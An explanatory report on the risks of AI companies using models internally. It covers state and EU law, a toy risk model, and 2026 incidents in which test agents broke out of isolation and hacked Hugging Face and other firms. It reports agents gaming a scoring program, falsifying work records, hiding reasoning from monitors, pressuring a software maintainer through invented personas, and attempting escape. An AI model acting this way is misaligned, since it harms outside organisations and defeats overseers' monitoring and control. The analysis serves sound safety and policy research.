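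OpenAI restricted its own use of Astra before releasing it. In July 2026, agents running other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it improved isolation and monitoring. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It paused all internal Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

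On August 18, OpenAI still had many of these activities on hold, along with its largest planned training run. It was moving safety research to the new, more secure systems first. It acknowledged that its earlier monitoring had not covered every training run or other use in which models had tools. The large run restarted on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model, and it released Astra to the public two days later.

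The sequence took 27 days from the first announcement to release. It shows that a company can apply safeguards to its own work for reasons other than protecting customers, even when this delays research. But OpenAI added many of the controls after the model had acquired the ability, although its framework requires them during development. It also decided for itself which work could continue and when the new controls were good enough. Since then, an internal version of Astra has had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it.

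The episode also led OpenAI to start rewriting its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that models were reaching the thresholds imagined in a framework that mostly dated from 2023. Axios also reported that Anthropic was not broadly slowing its development.

### Trusted outside users

There is now a middle tier of access between staff and the public. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to trusted outside users, and its own staff also use it heavily. It offers Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, to everyone. Model 2 remains inside the company.

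Anthropic also lets trusted users bypass the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. In its 2024 plan, the company proposed vetting partners for their overall trustworthiness and the benefit of their intended use. The intended use matters because even an honest person has a weak claim to a dangerous ability they don't need. For example, a vaccine laboratory could pass both tests for biology and still have no reason to use a model that writes hacking tools.

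OpenAI gave different groups of users access to different abilities in Astra. It planned to extend access for advanced security work from its first testers to defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's published hacking results for Astra came from the Daybreak Blue version, so they overstate what an ordinary customer could do. Accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk get a version that refuses more requests than usual.

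These arrangements weaken the case for using employment as the dividing line. If a bank's security team can have a less restricted model because of its work, an AI company's marketing staff do not need the same model just because they are employees. Persson similarly argues that reasons for accepting more risk apply to particular activities, not to employment as such. A company could therefore test everyone the same way, by asking what each person needs the model for and how the risk will be contained.

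A small group of outsiders can still present risks that staff do not. Google DeepMind may skip its full assessment of dangerous abilities when it gives a model to a few trusted testers, if its reviewers accept the remaining risk. It also said in the 2026 survey that it does not log what outside evaluators ask its models before release, to protect the evaluators' intellectual property. That privacy helps evaluators stay independent of the company, but it means Google has to rely more on choosing them well.

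## What does the law require of AI systems used only inside a company?

Most of the rules on internal models described so far are companies' own policies, which the companies can change. California can now seek penalties from large developers that break their published safety rules, and New York will be able to do so from January 2027. Both states also require regular reports on the risks of internal use. The European Union's AI Act may require more, but the European Commission and some lawyers disagree about whether it covers models that a company is still testing. The US federal government has a voluntary framework for models approaching release.

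### California's SB 53

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so use by a company's own staff does not count. Before or when it deploys a new model, a developer must publish a transparency report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer does not have to publish this report for a model that only its staff use, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

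Giving outsiders access to a model doesn't count as deployment either if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. This exception probably covers contractors who rate a model's answers, even tens of thousands of them. It would not cover a bank that gets a less restricted model for its own security work. The developer must then publish a report, even though the general public cannot use the model.

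Large developers have two other duties that do cover internal use. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades their oversight. They must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and reports in writing.

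Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an unsupervised model, or a model that evades control. The law does not set an acceptable level of this risk or specify which safeguards a company must use. A company can loosen its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

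Developers submit the summaries through a confidential portal, which Cal OES describes on its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may read them. From January 2027, Cal OES must publish anonymised information each year about critical safety incidents, but not about the summaries.

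Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. If an internal agent broke into another firm's computers and did $10 million of damage without injuring anyone, the developer would probably have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer to escape its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it would not count.

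Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. A company's failure to follow its own framework counts as a violation.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same thresholds and much of the same wording. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 and the final one on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports.

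| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| Summaries on internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or another schedule the office agrees to |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of establishing, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
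| Registration of large developers | None | Required, with renewal at least every two years |
| Sharing summaries with other agencies | No specific provision | Allowed at the office's discretion |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires registration for internal work as well as products. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The office can use these statements to see which companies to watch, though they list owners, addresses and contacts rather than models. The law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

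The office can also write regulations, which may include further reporting requirements, so it could ask for more detail about internal models without a new law. A federal law could still override both states' laws. Wiley notes that New York's law conflicts with the Trump administration's wish for a single national law instead of differing state rules.

### "Placed on the market" and "put into service"

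The EU's AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A system is a model plus whatever makes it usable, such as an interface, tools and connections to other software. A company places a model or system on the market when it first makes it available in the EU in the course of business, even for free. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system for first use, including "for own use".

Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act covers a company that deploys a system to its own staff in the EU. It might not cover a company whose only users are staff in San Francisco, because the use has to be in the EU.

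However, the Act's main duties for companies such as OpenAI concern models. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", including loss of control. The clause on who must comply mentions such models only when a company places them on the market, so a model used only inside the company might seem exempt.

Recital 97, an explanatory passage that helps courts interpret the Act, narrows this opening. If a provider builds its model into a system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Kwon and Casper think this covers most internal models in regular use, because companies connect them to tools and infrastructure. But the recital makes an exception for models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could use this exception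 more easily for a model that drafts staff memos than for one that writes the code of its next commercial model.

The Act also has two exemptions for research:

- **Article 2(6)** exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model built for safety experiments. They argue that speeding up the development of commercial models doesn't qualify.
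- **Article 2(8)** exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. The exemption ends once real internal use begins, if that use counts as putting into service.

### What the EU's Code of Practice adds

The voluntary Code of Practice sets out how providers can meet the Act's duties. Signatories such as OpenAI and Anthropic agree to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. They define their own risk tiers and decide what level of risk is acceptable, so a company could treat internal use as safer and apply weaker safeguards to it.

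The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, receives each company's general safety framework. It gets a detailed report on a model's abilities and test results only when the company places the model on the market. For a model used only inside the company, Kwon and Casper expect the office to see mainly the framework and any reports of serious incidents. Those incidents include serious cybersecurity breaches, so the Code would cover some break-ins that California's definition does not.

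### The dispute over testing

In summer 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. The companies had not sold or released anything to those organisations, so the incidents raised the question of whether the AI Act applied.

The Commission says the EU AI Act covers models used only inside a company. It told Tech Policy Press that providers' duties for a model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also believes the AI Office has the legal power to act, but he thinks it lacks political backing, resources and expertise.

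According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, lawyers on the other side rely on the exemption for testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", built around the moment a product enters the market. Gori sees no consensus on how the office's powers apply to a model that has not entered the market.

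The Commission has an easier argument if a model is eventually released, because its developer will have to show how it managed the risks during training and testing. If the model never leaves the company, the Commission must first show that internal use brought it under the Act. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's own report, an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the July break-in. She argues that unreleased models may still be covered and that companies cannot assume they are exempt.

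Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for trials that a company deliberately runs outside a laboratory or simulation. A model that escapes from a simulation by accident does not fit that description well.

Incident reports raise the same problem. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the July break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in but did not file a required report about an earlier incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes code. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged this failure to report.

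### The planned EU investigations

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. Constantin writes that both companies then gave it documents voluntarily, but that it found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The first round went to providers of the most advanced models worldwide. Among other things, the office asked about security, including whether models run in environments they cannot escape. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on October 14 that the Commission was investigating the two companies.

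People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or slip to January, and that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On the record, a Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was studying the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission had not announced any formal proceedings by December 6.

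The possible fines are much larger than California's. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, or $300 million on sales of $10 billion. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its recall, but these powers do little against a model that nobody outside the company can buy. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a company could also say it had shut down the model and moved to another. Pandit suggests that regulators could instead require limits on internet access until the company has fixed the problem.

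### The US federal government and California's lawsuit

An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes how the government also used export controls and requests to companies to influence what they released. The access period is counted back from a planned release, and a model that a company intends to keep for itself has no release date, however widely its staff use it.

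The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would go further. It would require developers of advanced systems to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) on request. This could apply even to a company that only uses its model internally. But the bill's ban on deploying a system without complying covers only systems that leave the developer's custody, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the bill would have no way to enforce its rules on purely internal systems. The bill lapses in early January 2027 if Congress has not passed it by then.

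Courts may set limits before Congress does. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the break-in foreseeable (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The harm began in an internal test, so the case could show whether a developer can be liable to the state for how it tests a model, even if no customer was involved. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

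### Unclear scope

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these laws: unclear scope, one-off assessments of systems that keep changing, and regulators' lack of information. They wrote in January 2026, before the AI Office could enforce the EU's rules.

Their criticism of the laws' scope is stronger for the EU than for the two states. They object that neither California nor New York defines "extensively" in the phrase "use it extensively internally". But that phrase appears only in the requirement that a framework explain how the company reviews its safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The requirements to manage risks from internal use and to send summaries have no such qualifier, so a developer cannot avoid the summaries by arguing that its staff use a model only occasionally.

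The word "any" may leave a larger loophole. Both states require a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but neither specifies which models a developer must assess. If a company's framework lets it skip assessing a particular model, it may have nothing to summarise. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to some of SB 53's definitions by January 2027, but "deploy" is not among them.

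### Changing systems and fixed reports

The second gap exists in all three jurisdictions. As Kwon and Casper point out, a company may disclose nothing about changes to an internal model between reports, because it decides which changes are large enough to matter.

A six-week period of internal use, like Mythos Preview's, can begin and end between two summaries sent three months apart. Even a report sent on time could therefore reach Cal OES after staff had used the model for weeks and customers had started using it.

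The EU's Code deals with this better on paper. Signatories must evaluate a model again when it crosses certain thresholds, such as an increase in computing power or new tools. They must also update their report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. But the provider still makes that judgement, and might never consider a long series of small changes material.

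### What regulators can find out

Customers, journalists and outside researchers can examine a released model, but regulators learn about an internal one mainly from its developer. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where NRC inspectors work on site and can see live monitoring data. SB 53 does not give Cal OES the power to inspect a model or demand the full assessment behind a summary. It forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the state would probably need an insider to reveal one, so the law protects some whistleblowers.

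The EU's position has improved since Kwon and Casper wrote, because the AI Office can now demand information, obtain access to models and run its own evaluations. But the office still needs to know there is something to investigate. The October requests followed incidents that the companies had disclosed themselves, and the lack of a report on RubyGems suggests regulators cannot count on such disclosure.

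More informative reports would help even without new powers. In *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US research group, propose one format that would satisfy California, New York and the EU's Code. A company would write a report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. In the report, it would describe the safeguards and the remaining risk, and argue that the model is safe to deploy.

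The guide by Maheshwari and colleagues would generally let companies focus on their most capable or most dangerous internal model, which keeps the work manageable. Companies would give regulators most information about threats from their own staff in confidence, since publishing it could help a malicious employee. Reports would mostly keep up with changing systems, because a new model would trigger a report whatever the date. But the guide is voluntary, and a regulator would still need a way to check what a company wrote.

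### Lower, equal or different?

California and New York require large developers to follow their frameworks for both internal and released models, but the disclosure rules differ. Developers must publish a report on a released model, while they cover an internal model in a confidential summary that the people it might harm cannot read. Neither state sets a maximum risk for any model, so neither has a double standard like the radiation limits, with a higher maximum for models that only staff use.

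In the EU, the answer depends on the dispute over models in testing. If the Commission is right, companies must assess and reduce systemic risk equally for internal and released models, but can report on the internal ones in less detail. If its critics are right, these duties don't apply to a model that stays in testing, so the standard for internal use is lower. The federal framework is also weaker for internal use, since even its voluntary review doesn't cover models that a company never plans to release.

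## Who is put at risk when a company uses its own AI systems?

In several incidents in 2026, developers' internal use of AI models harmed organisations that had no part in the work. California and New York let developers publish less about internal models than about released ones, which would be reasonable if internal use mainly endangered the staff who chose to work with the models.

### Users, the company and outsiders

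The risks to users themselves are usually the mildest. An employee may follow a model's wrong advice about a medicine, and a contractor who spends all day rating violent answers may find the work distressing. Weaker filters make distressing content more likely. Far more people face the same kinds of harm as customers.

The company can lose more, because an agent with permission to change code can break it, delete records or reveal trade secrets. In early July 2026, agents overloaded one of OpenAI's internal software services until it stopped working, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two weeks later, agents gained administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or products, but it had to repair its systems and delay research.

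People outside the company face the widest range of harms:

- An agent may attack their computers or publish their data.
- Thieves may steal the model's weights and run it without safeguards.
- An employee may use the model to help make a weapon.
- The company may lose control of a model, so that nobody can reliably stop or correct it.
- A few insiders may use a very capable model to gain power over everyone else.

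These are all third-party risks, and none of them requires the company to have released anything.

### The argument that the worst risks come before release

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR argued that companies' safety policies focused too much on the moment of release. METR accepted that testing before release suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars and children's toys, and would also suit AI if most of the danger came from malicious customers or mass adoption.

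A powerful model can endanger the public before the company releases it. METR's examples are theft, misuse by employees, and agents that pursue aims nobody gave them. Such an agent might sabotage research or copy itself to computers the company does not control. It could do this during training, before staff start using it.

Theft is especially hard to rule out once a model exists, because the trained weights are still worth stealing even after a company ends the other risks of internal use by stopping that use. METR points out that laboratories studying dangerous pathogens need strong security long before anyone deploys their work. It also objects that when a company announces a model only at release, the company has already exposed people to these risks without their knowledge or consent.

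In April 2025, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, examined two of the most extreme possibilities. The first is loss of control. A company might unknowingly use a scheming model for AI research, or even to replace safety researchers. The model could then gain access to computers and other resources while appearing to do its job.

The other possibility is a concentration of power. AI that speeds up AI research helps the leading company most, so its lead could keep growing. The company might also release fewer models to protect that lead. Stix and colleagues suggest that it could gather enough power to disrupt democratic institutions without outsiders noticing. They present this as a scenario and acknowledge that people outside the companies know little about internal use.

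### The case for a contained model with few users

A model with 5,000 vetted users gives criminals far fewer opportunities than one with 100 million customers. A company that uses a model only internally knows who its users are, can keep the model on its own machines and can withdraw it without disrupting anyone else's business. OpenAI (2026) says that after the Hugging Face break-in it deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and blocked researchers' access to it. A developer could not do the same with a model whose weights it had already published.

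METR agrees that testing before release can prevent many harms, including cybercrime by customers and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons, but argues that such testing is insufficient.

Some people in the industry would keep the most powerful models in-house permanently. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, describes a debate at both companies over whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Customers might still get specialised products for business or science. Restricting the models this way would reduce misuse by the public, but it would also make the concentration of power that Stix and colleagues fear more likely.

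Access restrictions also work only if they keep unauthorised users out. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic reportedly 'lost control' of its most dangerous AI model* relays reports that an unauthorised group got into Mythos, Anthropic's restricted model for cybersecurity. If those reports are accurate, the short list of approved users did not show who was using the model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the trouble, although agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

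OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them still exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, so they could fool it. The attack was unnecessary even for that purpose, because most agents already had the hidden code and OpenAI's program did not check how they had obtained it.

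The agents' written reasoning shows that some recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway. Others refused, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data.

METR's investigation had limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week of activity. There were so many records that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The broad account is well supported, but the numbers are estimates.

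Hugging Face suffered most of the outside damage. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and keys that open its systems. The company found no sign of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public, but it had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and hire outside specialists. It also advised its users to replace their access keys as a precaution. OpenAI's agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

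According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warning signs and did not connect the attack to its own agents until July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

Hugging Face also had less freedom to use AI than its attackers did. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' filters could not distinguish an investigator from a hacker and blocked them, so the staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead. OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards for its own tests, while Hugging Face was subject to the safeguards that apply to the public. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted outside users.

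OpenAI ran the tests without the standing instructions, filters and automatic reviews that accompany its products, because it wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. It already monitored the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but not of the agents in these tests. It had isolated the test environment, but the agents escaped through previously unknown software flaws.

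The missing safeguards probably mattered a great deal. In later tests, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the internal model's tendency to break into computer systems more than a hundredfold. It also estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved its monitoring using lessons from the incident.

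### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude might have had internet access. It found six runs, across three incidents, in which Claude had broken into real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes each as an exercise in which Claude had to find a secret on a fictional company's computers. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing partner had left the connection open.

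In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's. It extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's live data. In another run, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed during the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company that the model had not targeted, and Mythos 5 then used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.

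In the remaining run, an internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped after recognising that its target was real. It may have stopped by chance, since it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from points in the record of that run. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. By then the company had searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other cases as serious.

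The models had their usual safety training but lacked the hacking filters and monitoring used in Anthropic's products. Later tests found that the filters on the public model Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents disclosed in July. One of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

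Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When Anthropic edited the record to make the real internet easier to recognise, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

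### The UK institute's tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is a trusted outside user, but its tests created some of the same dangers as internal use. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of hacking exercises in July 2026. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the internet that targeted real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

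In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledged that several cases came close to causing harm and that preventing it depended on human vigilance.

AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' hacking filters off. It also had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran. Its general security monitoring eventually detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the tests within an hour of the alert.

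AISI cautions that these conditions were unusual and that it has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. But it concludes that agents in internal research or other settings with privileged access can cause harm, as can people who misuse public models. OpenAI has reported similar incidents at outside testers, including one in which a misconfigured environment gave models internet access.

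### How well the incidents fit the two views

Better containment would have prevented much of this. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. AISI could have restricted internet access too.

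OpenAI's experience is harder for supporters of containment to explain, because the company had isolated its tests and checked the isolation, and the agents still got out. A model good enough at hacking to need containment may also be good at escaping it, so the company needs other defences in case isolation fails.

The argument that internal use is less risky because it has few users is even weaker. A few employees can start tens of thousands of agents, and vetting the employees does not show how the agents will behave.

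Most of these cases involved hacking tests, which push models to find ways around obstacles. But OpenAI also reported that an internal model published its results on a public site during a test unrelated to hacking, despite instructions to share them only within the company.

There may be many more incidents. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour, in testing and in the real world. Most had caused no known real-world harm, and some came from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The more serious disclosures included a breach of an Australian government website and 53 images from ChatGPT users that OpenAI's agents had leaked online.

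Other contacts with outsiders were milder. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents read public information on Securities and Exchange Commission sites. The company found no sign that the agents had used private accounts or changed anything. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, also found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department site.

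Anthropic and AISI had incidents with different models and different test conditions, so the problem underlying the Hugging Face incident is not unique to OpenAI. Some people at OpenAI regard that incident as a one-off that resulted from unusual tests and an unreleased model. They may be right that, with improved controls, an incident this severe won't happen again.

The incidents support METR's claim that a model can harm outsiders before release. The known losses were mainly data, credentials and time spent cleaning up. The incidents do not show that the most serious possible harms have happened, and nobody has linked them to stolen model weights or to help with biological weapons.

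Evidence for the scenarios described by Stix and colleagues is also limited. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to hide their actions. However, METR found that agents at OpenAI had studied how to falsify records of their own work, and that about 7% of the records it evaluated contained small falsifications. This behaviour was covert, although its aim was to pass a test. None of these incidents tests the prediction about hidden political power.

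### A simple model of misuse and model-caused harm

Internal use can reduce one kind of risk and increase another, as two formulas show.

Expected misuses = users × share who are malicious × share of their attempts that succeed

Expected model-caused incidents = runs × chance that a run goes wrong × share of those runs with enough access to harm outsiders

A run is one task that an agent carries out from start to finish. The figures below are invented for illustration. They cover one year and assume that each malicious user makes one attempt.

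| | Public release | Internal use |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 5,000 |
| Share who are malicious | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 1% | 100% |
| **Expected misuses** | **10** | **0.005** |
| Agent runs | 1 billion | 10 million |
| Chance that a run goes wrong | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| Share with enough access to harm outsiders | 1% | 10% |
| **Expected model-caused incidents** | **1** | **10** |

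Restricting the model to staff cuts misuse by a factor of 2,000, even though staff use it without filters. But model-caused incidents rise tenfold, so the total number of harmful events falls only from 11 to about 10.

In this example, there are a hundred times fewer internal runs, but each is a hundred times more likely to go wrong. The assumption about risk per run is consistent with OpenAI's finding about the effect of its usual product instructions and software, although that finding came from one kind of hacking test. The two differences cancel out, so the tenfold rise in incidents comes from internal agents' greater access.

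On these figures, the most effective precaution would be safeguards that made internal agents as well behaved as public ones, which would reduce expected model-caused incidents from 10 to 0.1. Cutting the share of runs with dangerous access from 10% to 1% instead would reduce them to 1. Perfect vetting of staff would prevent only the 0.005 expected misuses. If the same staff each started ten times as many runs, expected model-caused incidents would rise to 100.

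Actual rates vary too much to put a single figure into the formula. Anthropic's first review found about one harmful run per 23,500 that might have had internet access. AISI found unauthorised actions in about one in 12 runs, with internet access on and filters off. Anthropic's wider search found seven harmful runs among 481 million records, but it covered many kinds of work besides hacking. The risk seems to depend heavily on how much a model can access and what its operator has asked it to do.

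Rare incidents also add up when a model is run many times. Mills reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of tests designed so that the task was impossible without escaping. At that rate, 100,000 such tests would produce 1,500 attempts.

The risk model counts every event equally, but one employee who used a helpful-only AI model to make a biological weapon could do more harm than many customers who used a public one for fraud. It also treats each run as independent. At OpenAI, agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, which let them do things that none had managed alone. When agents work together like this, the harm can grow faster than the number of runs.

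Neither formula includes theft. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals the weights and publishes them. If that happened, all 1,000 malicious members of the public in the example could use the model without safeguards. This adds ten expected misuses a year, as many as the public release. The company faces this risk whether or not it releases the model, so it can't count on a small staff to keep misuse low.

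### Outsiders as a plant's neighbours

An employee who reads disturbing answers from a model is like a technician who receives a radiation dose at work. It makes sense to ask whether the employee agreed to the risk, understands it and can refuse it. Hugging Face was like someone living next to a nuclear plant, because it had no part in the tests and no chance to refuse them.

The public radiation limit still applies to people living near a nuclear plant, even if its workers accept higher doses. By the same reasoning, an AI company is not entitled to expose outsiders to more danger from an internal model than from a released one just because its own staff are trained and willing to take the risk.

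Dangerous tests can benefit outsiders, because developers use the results to design safeguards. But a company that cites this benefit would still have to protect the people its tests might harm, just as a nuclear plant's benefit to society does not raise the radiation dose limit for people who live nearby.

AI companies cannot reliably predict who their systems will harm. A nuclear plant can estimate the radiation dose to its most exposed neighbour, but Anthropic could not have made a similar estimate for the security company that installed Mythos 5's software, because the company did not know it would be affected and the model had not predicted it. A developer therefore has to control what its agents can do and reach.

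"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills in November 2026, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. A company could still test a model without filters if isolation and monitoring protected outsiders at least as well as the filters would.

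## Can AI company staff consent to these risks?

Many AI company employees can validly consent to risks that fall only on themselves, because they understand the dangers, earn good salaries and could work elsewhere. But the serious harms from internal use fall mostly on other people. Contractors also have less information than employees and less power to refuse.

### What employees know

People can consent only to risks they know about, and AI researchers know a good deal about the risks of AI. Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, before resigning in September 2026 with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Two senior Anthropic employees publicly supported parts of his warning, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Evan Hubinger,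 who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

These researchers are much better informed than the cleanup workers at the Mound nuclear site, whose employer left their samples unanalysed. But knowing that a danger exists doesn't tell them how large it is. A radiation worker can learn that 50 years at 20 mSv a year adds a risk of about 4%, based on decades of health data, while Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement about something that has never happened.

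Models may also mislead the people who study them. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, cites sources who say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" to satisfy human monitors. An employee who agrees to work with a model because it passed its tests may be relying on results the model distorted.

Knowledge also varies between and within companies. Coxon said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing to be first. An accountant at either company may know little more about an unreleased model than a customer does.

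### Pay and the freedom to leave

A researcher with offers from several AI companies can refuse dangerous work more easily than the Appalachian miner in Shrader-Frechette's example could. Many researchers also have reasons besides money to do the work, such as believing they can make AI safer, so their jobs could pass even Hughes's strict test for hazard pay.

But high pay can make it harder to object. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Employees on work visas can also face pressure not to object, because losing the job may mean losing the right to stay in the country.

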